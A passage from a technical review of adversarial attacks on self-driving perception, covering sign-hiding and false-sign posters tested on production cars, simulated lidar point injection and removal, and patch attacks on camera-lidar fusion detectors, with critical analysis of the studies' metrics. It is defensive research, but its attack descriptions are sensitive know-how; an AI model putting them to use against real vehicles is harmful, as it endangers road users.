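Wang and colleagues also prove that, at equal success rates per segment, appearing attacks are never harder than hiding attacks, because a hiding attack has to succeed in every segment and an appearing attack in at least one.

They then reprinted the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors over a range of 30 m, using the detectors the original teams had designed them on. The last column below averages SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second.

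| Attack on a stop sign | Weakest 5 m range | Average over all ranges | Whole approach (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m, but in only one frame in ten between 5 and 10 m. Averaging the success rates across distances gives a higher score than multiplying them, because a single low rate keeps the product low. On six other detectors, the three attacks succeeded on average in 39.1% of frames and 12.6% of whole approaches.

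The change of metric can also reverse or shrink the difference between two attacks. Measured by frames on its own detector, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. Over a whole approach, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The gap was wider on the six other detectors, at 64.2% against 12.4%. A refinement to an RP2 appearing attack raised its frame-level success by 22% but its whole-approach rate only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked well enough for the system to memorise the fake sign.

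### Whether memory explains the failures

Spatial memorisation cannot explain the pattern of results by itself. C1 does not have it, yet resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against C2, which does.

C1 is not a perfect comparison, however. The shortest gap in the memory test was 20 seconds, so C1 may hold a sign in memory for less than that. The scoring may also have worked against the attacker, as memory does. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so a brief detection could have been enough to make the attack fail.

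Poor transfer is at least as likely a cause. If a pattern designed on YOLO v5 has no effect on a carmaker's detector, the attack fails whether or not the car remembers signs. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor. They say they don't know why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable, but suggest that a manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms or may be slow to adopt newer models. Separating memory from poor transfer would require the frame-by-frame output of the car's own detector, which the manufacturer could record but outsiders usually can't.

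By the researchers' formula, the car-park tests were much harder for a hiding attack than ordinary driving would be, because the cars moved slowly. A 30 m approach contains about 27 half-second segments at 8 km/h and about 4.5 at 48 km/h. A pattern with an 80% chance of hiding a sign in each segment would succeed on only about 0.25% of approaches at the lower speed, compared with 37% at the higher. This makes the two successes against C2 more impressive, and the 28 failures weaker evidence that the cars are safe on the road. The 12.6% predicted for ordinary speeds and the 6.67% measured at 8 km/h therefore match less closely than they appear to.

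The formula multiplies the segment rates as if they were independent, which is unlikely because the same sign, light and camera are present throughout an approach. If a pattern works in one segment because the sun is behind the car, it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, where the day's conditions make an attack succeed in every segment or fail in every segment, an 80% rate per segment would mean 80% for the whole approach, for both hiding and appearing attacks. The true figure in the worked example probably lies between 37% and 80% for hiding, and between 80% and 99.9% for appearing.

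The formula also treats the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the chance of hiding it throughout a segment. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the car's rule for storing a sign. If a car stores a sign only after detecting it in ten frames in a row, a pattern that hides the sign in a random 80% of frames would almost always succeed, whereas the formula gives 37%. SysHA is useful for showing that a high average can conceal a weak range that makes the whole attack fail, but its values are rough.

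None of this covers the attack tested on GTSRB, which makes a model read one sign as another. Wang and colleagues left it for later work because the outcome depends on how a car handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to succeed at long range, where the sign is small, but if a newer speed limit replaces an older one, only the last few metres matter. Morgulis and colleagues showed that such an attack can work on a car, but did not establish which rule the car followed.

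### When a late detection is too late

A car that has to stop by itself needs to detect a sign earlier than a car that only shows the sign on its dashboard, where detection at the last moment can be enough. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied the case where the car has to stop, using simulation, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, before the tests on C1 to C4.

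They filmed printed stop signs from 45 m to 4 m away along a driving lane and measured how often four detectors detected the signs in each stretch of road. They then ran self-driving software in a simulator and removed stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard steering and braking control.

The tests paired RP2, SIB and FTE with the detectors in five combinations, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. On average the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

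Most of this is due to the tracker, which starts to follow an object after detecting it in a few consecutive frames and drops it only after missing it in several. To make the car run the stop sign, an attack has to keep the tracker from following the sign when the car must start to brake. At 30 mph, that is about 15 m from the sign, and YOLO v3 still detected SIB's altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

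The researchers then adapted the attacks to a moving car in two ways. First, they weighted sign sizes by how often each occurs as the car approaches, whereas earlier attacks had been optimized for all sizes equally. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 20 pixels occurs four times as often as a width of 40. Second, they concentrated on the range from the distance at which the detector first finds the sign down to the braking distance, because hiding the sign no longer matters once the car is too close to stop.

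| Attack and detector | Hidden in critical range, original | Hidden in critical range, redesigned | Runs past the stop line, original | Runs past the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 0% | 40–100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 0% | 10–100% |

The ranges in the last column cover different speeds, and the rates are highest at the highest speeds because the braking distance is longer. The 10% figure also required adjusting the pattern further. Across the speeds in the table, the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points.

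The redesigned FTE attack would fail against a driver's display but could still endanger a car that brakes by itself, so the definition of success matters. It never hid the sign from YOLO v5 between 5 and 10 m, so its SysHA would be zero, and a car with spatial memorisation would show the stop sign on its dashboard. But at 35 mph the simulated car crossed the line in all ten runs, because by that distance it was too late to brake.

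These attackers had full access to the detectors, a large advantage over the transfer attacks on production cars. The simulation also removed detections at random, frame by frame. Real failures tend to affect consecutive frames, which makes a tracker drop an object, so the zero violation rates for the original attacks may be too low. Those rates also depend on the settings. At 35 mph, with various trackers and braking strengths, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, against about 98% for the redesigned one. Wang and colleagues report the same RP2 rates by distance here as in the later retest, so the two studies are not independent measurements of that attack.

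### False signs on two production cars

Under SysAA, getting a car with memory to accept a false sign should be much easier than hiding a real sign from it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of false signs on two production cars, and the results fit that expectation.

The DiffSign attack steers a text-to-image generator towards pictures that a detector identifies as a particular sign but that lack features people rely on, such as the word "STOP". The result might be a picture of a ghost or a panda in roughly the shape and colours of a road sign. An attacker could put it on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

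The researchers designed the pictures using YOLO v5, without access to the cars' software, and printed them as 60 × 60 cm posters. They aimed to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one car, a "Children Crossing" warning. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster ahead of the car or off to one side. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97% of all runs.

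This shows that false signs can transfer to production cars very reliably, but not that image generation made the difference. The car tests did not include the older SIB posters, which a car that memorises signs might also have accepted. DiffSign does transfer better between research detectors. In a digital test, it fooled the seven detectors it was not designed on in 42% to 100% of images. SIB fooled the detector it was designed on in 98.6% of images, but the others in only 0.5% to 20.4%.

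Ma and colleagues also found that their false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. They argue that the car's memory of the sign would still raise the success rate over a whole approach to 100%. That is plausible for a car that memorises a sign after a brief detection, but they did not drive the production cars at night.

Timing matters for false signs as well. In a simulated self-driving car, DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while SIB's poster of a false stop sign caused none. The detector recognised the poster only from about 15 m away, too late to affect the car's decisions. Yet SIB's appearing attack had scored 87.6% on SysAA, which counts a detection at any distance as a success.

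The researchers also surveyed 121 people about the images. Only 21% thought DiffSign's images contained a real sign of the target type, and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for SIB and 14% for FTE. DiffSign is less conspicuous than the older posters, but most people still found it odd. The survey did not test whether a passing driver would notice the poster or report it.

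The gap between the 97% for false signs and the 6.67% for hidden ones may not be due to memory, because the attacks, the signs and probably the cars were different. Ma and colleagues do not name the two cars they tested. The research teams also overlap, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on this study, the 2023 simulations and the tests on C1 to C4. A fairer comparison would use stickers and posters designed on the same detector and tested on the same cars at normal road speeds. It would also need a group of cars without spatial memorisation, because one such car is too few to show the effect of memory.

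## What lidar and radar measure of a sign, and how they are attacked

A pattern printed to fool a camera has little effect on lidar or radar, because neither gives a usable view of a sign's printed face. But both sensors have their own weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit some of them without touching the sign.

### What lidar records

A sign stands out in lidar data because it is a flat plate at a typical height and its retroreflective coating gives strong returns, which the sensor records as high intensity. US regulations require this coating so that drivers can see signs at night, according to *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019). One common 16-beam lidar reports intensity from 0 to 255, and *Local Descriptor for Robust Place Recognition using LiDAR Intensity* (2018) explains that values above 100 indicate retroreflective surfaces such as signs.

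The main limit on what lidar measures of a sign is the number of points that land on it. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lidar used for the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving data, takes a reading every 0.136 degrees horizontally. The table gives the calculated number of points from one scan that would fall on a square sign 0.75 m wide, assuming that the lidar's rows are 0.3 degrees apart. The camera column is for an image 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree view.

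| Distance | Lidar points on the sign | Camera pixels on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | About 450 | About 62,000 |
| 30 m | About 50 | About 6,900 |
| 100 m | 4 or 5 | About 620 |
| 200 m | 1 | About 160 |

At 30 m, the lidar's points are about 7 cm apart horizontally and 16 cm vertically, which is too far apart to read a number whose strokes are a few centimetres wide.

At close range, lidar intensity might reveal some of a sign's printing. The best evidence comes from research on sign maintenance, which aims to find signs that have become too dull. Steele, Pranav and Tsai (2023), in *Traffic Sign Retroreflectivity Condition Assessment and Deterioration Analysis Using Lidar Technology*, used different intensity thresholds for different colours and types of coating, and got results comparable to manual measurements. Colour therefore appears to affect the return.

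Other results are less encouraging, even for measuring a sign's brightness, which should be much easier than reading the sign. *LIDAR for Maintenance of Pavement Reflective Markings and Retroreflective Signs* (Olsen, Parrish and colleagues, 2018) found that signs returned so much light that they saturated Oregon's survey lidar, which made reliable measurements impossible. A different scanner saturated less. *Improving Autonomous Vehicle Perception through Evaluating LiDAR Capabilities and Handheld Retroreflectivity Assessments* (2024) used lidars on two research cars in Győr, Hungary, and found only limited correlation between the lidars' intensity readings and those of a handheld instrument.

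For these reasons, systems with both sensors usually use lidar to help find the sign and the camera to read it. *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a review, describes methods that locate signs in the lidar data and then classify the matching part of the image. In a road test, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a 128-beam lidar to build a map and cameras to recognise the 34 signs placed on it.

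### What radar can add

Radar shows even less of a sign. Car radars commonly work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. At that wavelength, an antenna 10 cm wide cannot separate directions less than about 2 degrees apart. At 50 m, that angle spans about 2 m, more than twice the width of the sign in the table. A thin layer of ink also has almost no effect on radio waves that bounce off the metal behind it.

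Radar can help confirm that a solid, stationary object is present, but not that it is a stop sign. A missing echo is only weak evidence that there is no sign, because a flat plate can reflect the radar wave away from the car like a mirror. An attacker could in principle send false echoes or put up a reflector that makes a small object look large to the radar, but neither would change the number on a speed-limit sign.

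### Qualcomm's camera and lidar detector

Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm first tried to detect signs with a network that drew a 3D box around each one. This worked for cars and pedestrians but not for signs, partly because distant signs gave too few lidar returns, even after they merged several scans. The method also needed the camera and lidar to be almost perfectly aligned, because a drift of less than a degree or a timing error of milliseconds separated the lidar points from the sign in the image. At 100 m, an error of half a degree shifts a point by 87 cm, more than the width of many signs.

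In 3D detection on Qualcomm's data, performance fell quickly with distance. Average precision (AP) scores a detector from 0 to 1 on finding objects, placing boxes accurately and avoiding false reports. The AP for a single scan was 0.65 within 50 m and 0.14 between 150 and 200 m. Merging ten scans raised the longer-range AP to 0.20, but these scans came from later in the recording, so a moving car would not have them yet.

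The final detector searches the camera image and uses lidar as an aid:

1. It merges lidar scans from different moments, using the car's own movement to line them up.
2. It projects the points onto the camera image to make two maps, one of depth and one of intensity. The intensity map keeps the strongest return in each small area, so that a distant sign does not fade into its background.
3. In the fusion step, the network uses both maps to decide where to sample the image. It can shift towards a bright return, which corrects small misalignments between the sensors.
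4. It then gives most weight to areas that are both flat and as reflective as a sign. This should stop metal barriers from distracting it.

Adding lidar to the camera raised overall AP modestly, from 0.62 to 0.65. The gain was largest for signs smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, a group that includes signs 200 m away, where AP rose from 0.46 to 0.51. For the largest signs, it rose from 0.89 to 0.90.

The whole system, including its tracker, missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 sequences and more than 2,500 hours of driving. The miss ratio was 0.32% in urban areas and 1.16% on highways, where the car has less time to see each sign. The miss ratio counts only undetected signs, not false reports or misread signs. Lazar and colleagues give no miss ratio for the camera alone, so lidar's contribution to the 0.49% is unknown.

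On a separate set of difficult recordings, the tracker found only 74% of the labelled signs. The difficulty of the recordings explains part of the gap, but the two figures probably also measure different things. A sign that the system misses in some frames can still count as found if the system detects it in others.

All these results come from Qualcomm's internal data, and the paper does not test any adversarial attack. It mentions attacks once, in a list with glare, bad weather and darkness, as conditions in which cameras perform badly, and argues that lidar remains reliable in them. That is plausible for printed patterns, but the paper does not measure it. A low miss ratio in ordinary driving is not evidence of adversarial robustness, because nobody was trying to fool the system.

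Lidar may give an attacker a new way to make this system ignore a sign. The system can reclassify a sign with low lidar intensity as the back of a sign, and it discards backs as irrelevant to the driver. This rule raised the precision of the "back of sign" label from 81% to 83%. But the system might also discard the front of a sign if the coating has worn away or someone has covered it with a dull material. Lazar and colleagues did not test this.

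### Why lidar needs its own attacks

A printed pattern does not change the position of a sign's lidar points. It may change their intensity, but the attacker chose the pattern's colours to raise the loss of an image network, so there is no reason to expect the change in intensity to fool a lidar network.

Attacks on lidar work in other ways:

- **Injected points.** If light from another source arrives at the moment when a pulse could have returned, the sensor records a point where there is nothing.
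- **Removed points.** Interfering light can stop the sensor from recording real returns, which leaves a gap where an object stands.
- **Shaped or reflective objects.** An object's shape determines where its points fall, and a shiny surface can send the pulse away from the sensor. *InvRGB+L* (2025) compared a whiteboard with a matt wall and found that the whiteboard gave a strong return only where the beam hit it head-on, while the wall gave a similar return everywhere.

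Attacks that inject false points into lidar scans have become much more powerful. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers injected 140 points in 2020, up to 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. The 2023 attack caused false detections in 51–98% of cases on two older detectors. Another team showed in 2025 that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking.

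### Phantom and missing vehicles in ATLAS

Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS to test newer detectors against such attacks. They simulated the attacks on 195 Waymo drives of about 20 seconds each, without using attack hardware. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because the attack alters the sensor data before it reaches any network.

To inject a phantom vehicle, they inserted 100 to 1,000 lidar points from real vehicles into other scenes, 15–20 m ahead of the car, and modelled how the phantom would block the view of objects behind it. To remove a real vehicle, they deleted 90–100% of the points in a sector around it, using removal rates from earlier hardware tests. Each attack lasted 3.2 seconds.

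An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that overlapped the phantom by at least 70%. A removal succeeded if no box overlapped the real vehicle by that much, so a badly placed box also counted as a removal. Across nine detectors, injections succeeded in 7–54% of cases and removals in 50–100%. The table shows results for five of the detectors under the strongest injection at a fixed place on the road and under the widest removal sector, 60 degrees.

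| Detector | Scans used at once | Clean accuracy (mean AP, %) | Phantom vehicle detected | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better clean accuracy resist removal attacks better but are easier to fool with injected points. But the number of scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT and MSF-8f are almost equally accurate, yet DSVT, which uses one scan, behaves more like the less accurate CenterPoint. Either way, a detector's ranking depends on the attack, so a single robustness score would be misleading.

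The researchers suspect that a common training method makes injection easier. Developers often copy vehicles from one lidar scene into another to give the network more examples, which is very similar to what an injection attack does. Their evidence is indirect. When the researchers added a memory of earlier scans to another detector, it resisted removal slightly better but detected phantoms more often in five of six tests.

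The highest removal rates are weak evidence about the networks, because a lidar network cannot find an object that is absent from its data. With a 20-degree sector, the simulated attack deleted every point on the vehicle, and eight of the nine detectors missed it at least 99% of the time. Using earlier scans helped only a little. CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the targets as soon as the attack began, although three of its four scans were still clean. Its miss rate reached about 90% once all four were affected and fell to about 15% with the first clean scan.

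### Moving the points that are already there

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) altered recorded lidar data directly. They tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. In four of their five attacks, the attacker knew the detector's internals.

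The table gives the relative fall in average precision (AP) on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In each cell, the first figure is for cars and the second for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The table leaves out a fourth white-box attack, which targets the network's intermediate features.

| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
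| PointPillars | 10% / 24% | 85% / 37% | 26% / 18% | 0% / 1% |
| PillarNeSt | 20% / 39% | 32% / 55% | 25% / 41% | 0% / 0% |
| CenterPoint | 66% / 86% | 4% / 22% | 15% / 32% | 0% / 1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 39% / 82% | 8% / 32% | 21% / 35% | 0% / 3% |

The pattern follows how each detector divides up space. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small boxes, which preserve fine detail and so register small shifts. PointPillars and PillarNeSt use vertical columns, which hide small shifts but are more easily disturbed by added points. The newer detectors were far more accurate than PointPillars on clean data, but not reliably more robust.

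The detectors were also vulnerable with denser data. On Waymo, whose lidar has 64 beams compared with 32 for nuScenes, an attack that moved points lowered CenterPoint's AP for cars by 91% and FocalFormer3D's by 89%. This resembles the finding that extra pixels can help an attacker, but it isn't a controlled test of resolution because the two datasets differ in other ways.

Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that the models "are robust to black-box attacks" is too broad, because it rests on the weak results of one attack method, which strictly limited the distance between altered points. The attacks in ATLAS are also black-box, and they often succeeded because they added or removed most of an object. The changes an attacker is allowed to make to the data matter more here than whether the attacker knows the network.

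### What the vehicle tests suggest about signs

Both studies targeted vehicles or people rather than signs. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, smaller road users usually had larger losses than cars, so signs, which are also small, might be easy to disturb. But their strong returns make them unlike pedestrians, so they need to be tested directly.

A false sign plate should need fewer injected lidar points than a false vehicle. By the calculation above, a real sign has only about 50 points at 30 m, whereas the smallest injection in ATLAS used at least 100. But the injected points would not produce a readable sign face, so a sign would still have to be detected in the camera image.

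Hiding a sign from lidar is a clumsy attack. Even the narrowest removal sector in ATLAS, 10 degrees, would leave a gap more than 5 m wide at 30 m, which a system could treat as a sensor fault. The attack would also have no effect on a car that finds and reads signs by camera alone.

### Why colour values and metres cannot be compared

These results cannot show whether lidar is more robust than a camera, because the two kinds of study limit attacks in quantities that can't be converted into each other, such as colour values and metres. Camera studies limit the change in each colour value or the area of a sticker. Lidar studies limit how far points move, how many points the attacker adds or how wide a sector loses points.

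Expressing both limits as a share of the sensor's range does not make them comparable. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness scale and can be hard to see. The same share of the 245 m range of Zenseact's lidars would let an attacker move every point by up to 7.7 m, enough to put a sign on the other side of the road. Comparing each change with the sensor's normal noise would be more sensible. This would show how easily the change could go unnoticed in the data, but not how hard it is to make.

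Studies also measure success differently, so a 50% result could be the share of signs that a patch hid or changed, the share of phantom vehicles that a detector accepted, or a fall in average precision.

A fair comparison could give two teams the same money, time and knowledge of the car, then have one attack the camera and the other the lidar. The measure would be the share of approaches on which the car failed to stop at a stop sign. The teams' resources would have to include time at the roadside and the risk of being caught. A sticker is cheap and affects every car that passes, while a laser attack needs equipment aimed at a moving sensor but leaves no mark on the sign.

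The researchers could also choose one effect on driving, such as missing the stop line on half of all approaches, and find the cheapest attack on each sensor that causes it. The results would apply only to the car they tested, and would soon be out of date, since the number of points that researchers could inject grew more than a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025.

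## Whether combining sensors adds adversarial robustness

When an attack fools a car's camera, lidar can correct the mistake only if the system gives lidar enough weight and the lidar data are relevant to the task. With traffic signs, the second condition is often harder to meet.

### Whether a sign is there, and what it says

Log-odds make it easy to follow how two sensors combine. They are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability, so 0 means 50%, −2 means 12% and +3 means 95%. If the sensors' errors are independent, a system can simply add the evidence:

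log-odds of a sign = prior log-odds + camera evidence + lidar evidence

The prior log-odds reflect how likely a sign was before either sensor took a reading. Each sensor's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of its reading if there is a sign divided by the probability of that reading if there is none.

If the prior odds are even, the first term is 0. If the attacked camera then contributes −2 and the lidar +3, the total is +1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that a sign is there. The camera alone would give 12%.

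But lidar does not help read the speed limit on a sign. A 40 km/h sign and a 60 km/h sign use the same plate in the same place, so the lidar reading is equally probable for both and its evidence is 0. If the attack leaves the camera's evidence for the true limit at −2, the total stays at −2.

| Question | Camera | Lidar | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sign? | −2 | +3 | +1 | 73% |
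| Is there a sign? (stronger attack on the camera) | −4 | +3 | −1 | 27% |
| Is there a sign? (long range, few lidar points) | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Does the sign say 40 rather than 60? | −2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |

Fusion can therefore confirm that a sign exists without confirming which sign it is. Attacks on GTSRB make a model misclassify a sign, so lidar would help least against the kind of attack tested on that benchmark.

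Even for deciding whether a sign is present, lidar's help is limited, as the second and third rows show. A designer could cap the camera's evidence at −2 so that no attack on the camera could outweigh a strong lidar reading. But the system would then also discount correct camera evidence, such as evidence that a plate on a pole is an advertisement.

The same sum applies to false signs. If a picture of a sign on the back of a van gives the camera +2, and the lidar contributes −3 because it detects no plate of the right size, the probability of a sign is 27%. If the attacker mounts the picture on a sign-sized board, the lidar's contribution becomes positive too.

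Lidar generally cannot help determine what a sign means, but the sign's outline is a partial exception. American stop signs are octagonal and American speed-limit signs are rectangular, so lidar could reveal the error if a camera system mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. At 30 m, about 50 lidar points fall on a square plate 0.75 m wide, and about nine fewer would fall on a regular octagon of the same width, which covers 83% of the square. At 100 m, the difference is less than one point. German speed-limit signs are round, and a circle covers 79% of the square, so even at 30 m it would return only about two fewer points than the octagon.

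Map data can also help by changing the prior odds. If a stored map contributes +3 for a limit of 40 at that spot, the total for the true limit rises from −2 to +1, a probability of 73%. A sticker cannot alter the map, but maps go out of date and may lack temporary limits at roadworks. A car that gives its map this much weight will sometimes reject a genuine new limit.

### Most of the evidence concerns vehicles

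Sign recognition depends mainly on cameras, whereas obstacle detection and lane tracking can draw on several sensors, according to *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Attack research is similarly divided. Of the 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception that Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed in *SoK*, only seven concern fused systems, and all four on sign recognition target cameras. Yan and Yin's review also lists sign recognition and sensor fusion as separate targets in its attack table.

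A search of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found no attack on a fused traffic-sign detector, though one may exist. Nearly all experiments on fused models use cars, pedestrians and cyclists. These objects differ in shape, so lidar can help tell them apart as well as find them. These experiments may therefore overstate how much fusion would help a car read a sign.

Even so, researchers often recommend fusion as a defence. Khan and colleagues count 16 studies that propose multi-sensor defences, and note that such proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question.

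### A controlled comparison from 2020

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, tested directly whether a second sensor helps. They built four versions of YOLO v4 to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists:

- The camera version used only the colour image.
- The lidar version used only two maps made from the lidar points. One gave the depth at each pixel, and the other gave the distance from each pixel to the nearest real point.
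- The early-fusion version took the image and both maps as a single input with five channels.
- The late-fusion version processed the image and the maps in separate networks and then merged their features. Many researchers would call this midway fusion.

The researchers trained all four from scratch, because a network that had already learned from photographs might ignore the lidar.

Their attack extends the usual problem for one image to n sensors:

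maximise L(f(x₁ + m₁δ₁, …, xₙ + mₙδₙ), y) over the changes δᵢ

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for each attacked sensor, and δᵢ = 0 for the others

Here xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, δᵢ is the change to it, and εᵢ is that sensor's own perturbation budget. The mask mᵢ confines the change to part of the input. The researchers limited how much colour values could change in the camera image and how many metres each lidar point could move. In their main tests, the attacker knew the detector's internals and attacked one sensor at a time. One version of the attack could change the whole input, and another could change only the area inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to putting a sticker on a car.

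On 202 test scenes from Waymo, the fused detectors were more accurate than the single-sensor ones even before any attack. Mean AP, the average precision across the three classes, was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. The order was the same on KITTI, an older driving dataset.

The fused detectors also did better when the attack reached only one sensor. Early fusion's advantage over the camera version was largest when the attack could change the whole image. When the attack could change only the pixels inside cars' bounding boxes, early and late fusion did almost equally well. Both fused versions did far better than the lidar version when the attack moved lidar points. Part of the fused detectors' lead comes from their higher accuracy on clean data, but the researchers concluded that fusion improved robustness too.

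The form of the lidar data also mattered. AVOD, another fused detector in the study, was much more vulnerable to moved points than the YOLO versions. It converts lidar points into an overhead map, which preserves the shift of every point. The researchers suggested that converting points into a depth map, as the YOLO versions do, smooths out part of each shift.

### Training fused detectors to resist attacks

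Adversarial training often made the fused detectors worse. Training on attacks that changed the whole camera image lowered the early-fusion detector's mean AP on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to all camera attacks except the strongest, against which every version did badly. The same training made the late-fusion detector more robust, but only to attacks on the whole image.

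Training against attacks on the camera made the fused detectors much easier to fool through the lidar. Training against lidar attacks usually made them easier to fool through the camera too, but to a lesser extent. One possible reason is that a network that learns to rely less on one sensor relies more on the other.

The loss of clean accuracy was smaller on KITTI, as the table of mean AP shows.

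| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Whole camera image | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| Camera image, inside cars' boxes only | 0.441 | 0.422 |
| Whole lidar scan | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| Lidar scan, inside cars' boxes only | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Both sensors, whole inputs | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| Both sensors, inside cars' boxes only | 0.446 | 0.428 |

After training on whole-image attacks, early fusion lost 14% of its clean score on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. The camera-only detector lost 22% on KITTI, so fusion does not always make the loss larger. The drop to 0.200 shows that a large loss is possible, but it is probably not typical.

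Attacking both sensors during training worked slightly better. Early fusion became somewhat more robust than the original model to attacks on a whole image or a whole lidar scan, but late fusion still did worse than its original against camera attacks. All the models trained this way were less robust than the originals to attacks that moved only the lidar points inside cars' boxes.

The choice of training attack mattered more than Wang, Wu and colleagues had expected. In joint training, attacks confined to the boxes around cars almost always gave better results than attacks on whole inputs, even when the test attack changed the whole input. The researchers think training on unrealistically powerful attacks makes a detector too cautious. One such detector drew a box far larger than the car inside it.

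### Patches that only the camera records

A network that merges features does not keep the two sensors' evidence apart as the log-odds example does. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain the consequence with a small model. Let a₁ and a₂ be features from the camera, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ features from lidar. A simple fusion layer calculates each fused feature cᵢ as a weighted sum:

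cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature i changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The lidar features are still correct, but later layers receive only the mixtures. The damage depends on the weights, and training on clean data does not optimize them to limit the effect of a false camera feature.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on five camera-lidar detectors published in 2022, with full knowledge of each one. They inserted patches digitally into nuScenes images, adjusted for perspective, and left the lidar data unchanged. The first patch measured 2 × 2 m and lay on the road 7 m ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. They designed it on the first 245 frames of the scene and tested it on the next 245. In another scene, the second patch covered about a ninth of the rear of a moving vehicle ahead.

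The table shows mean AP for all objects with and without the road patch, and the detector's average score for the target vehicle with and without the patch on its rear.

| Detector | Mean AP, no patch | Mean AP, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
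| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |

The paper's headline result, the fall from 0.824 to 0.353, is the worst of five results in one scene. The road patch had no harmful effect on three of the five detectors. The patch on the vehicle worked against all five, and TransFusion, which the road patch had not affected, gave the patched vehicle the lowest score. A sticker on a sign is more like the patch on the vehicle, because it sits on the object the attacker wants to hide.

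Cheng and colleagues trace the difference to the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion detectors use a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another, so a patch on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian some distance away. The other three detectors use ResNet-50, which works mostly on small groups of neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet-50, the sensitive areas of the image shrank towards the objects.

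The road patch became less effective with distance. A larger version, 3 × 5 m, lowered BEVFusion-PKU's mean AP by 0.43 at 8 m and by 0.21 at 9 m, but had almost no effect at 9.5 m, and a traffic-sign system has to work at several times that range.

Cleaning up the camera image did not reliably stop the attack either. The researchers tried five methods on DeepInteraction, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. When these were mild enough to leave normal detection largely intact, the patch on the vehicle still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

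These results show that a detector can miss an object even when its lidar data are correct. Measuring how much the lidar helped would require a further test that attacks a camera-only detector in the same scenes, using patches designed for that detector.

### Attacks that make the sensors agree

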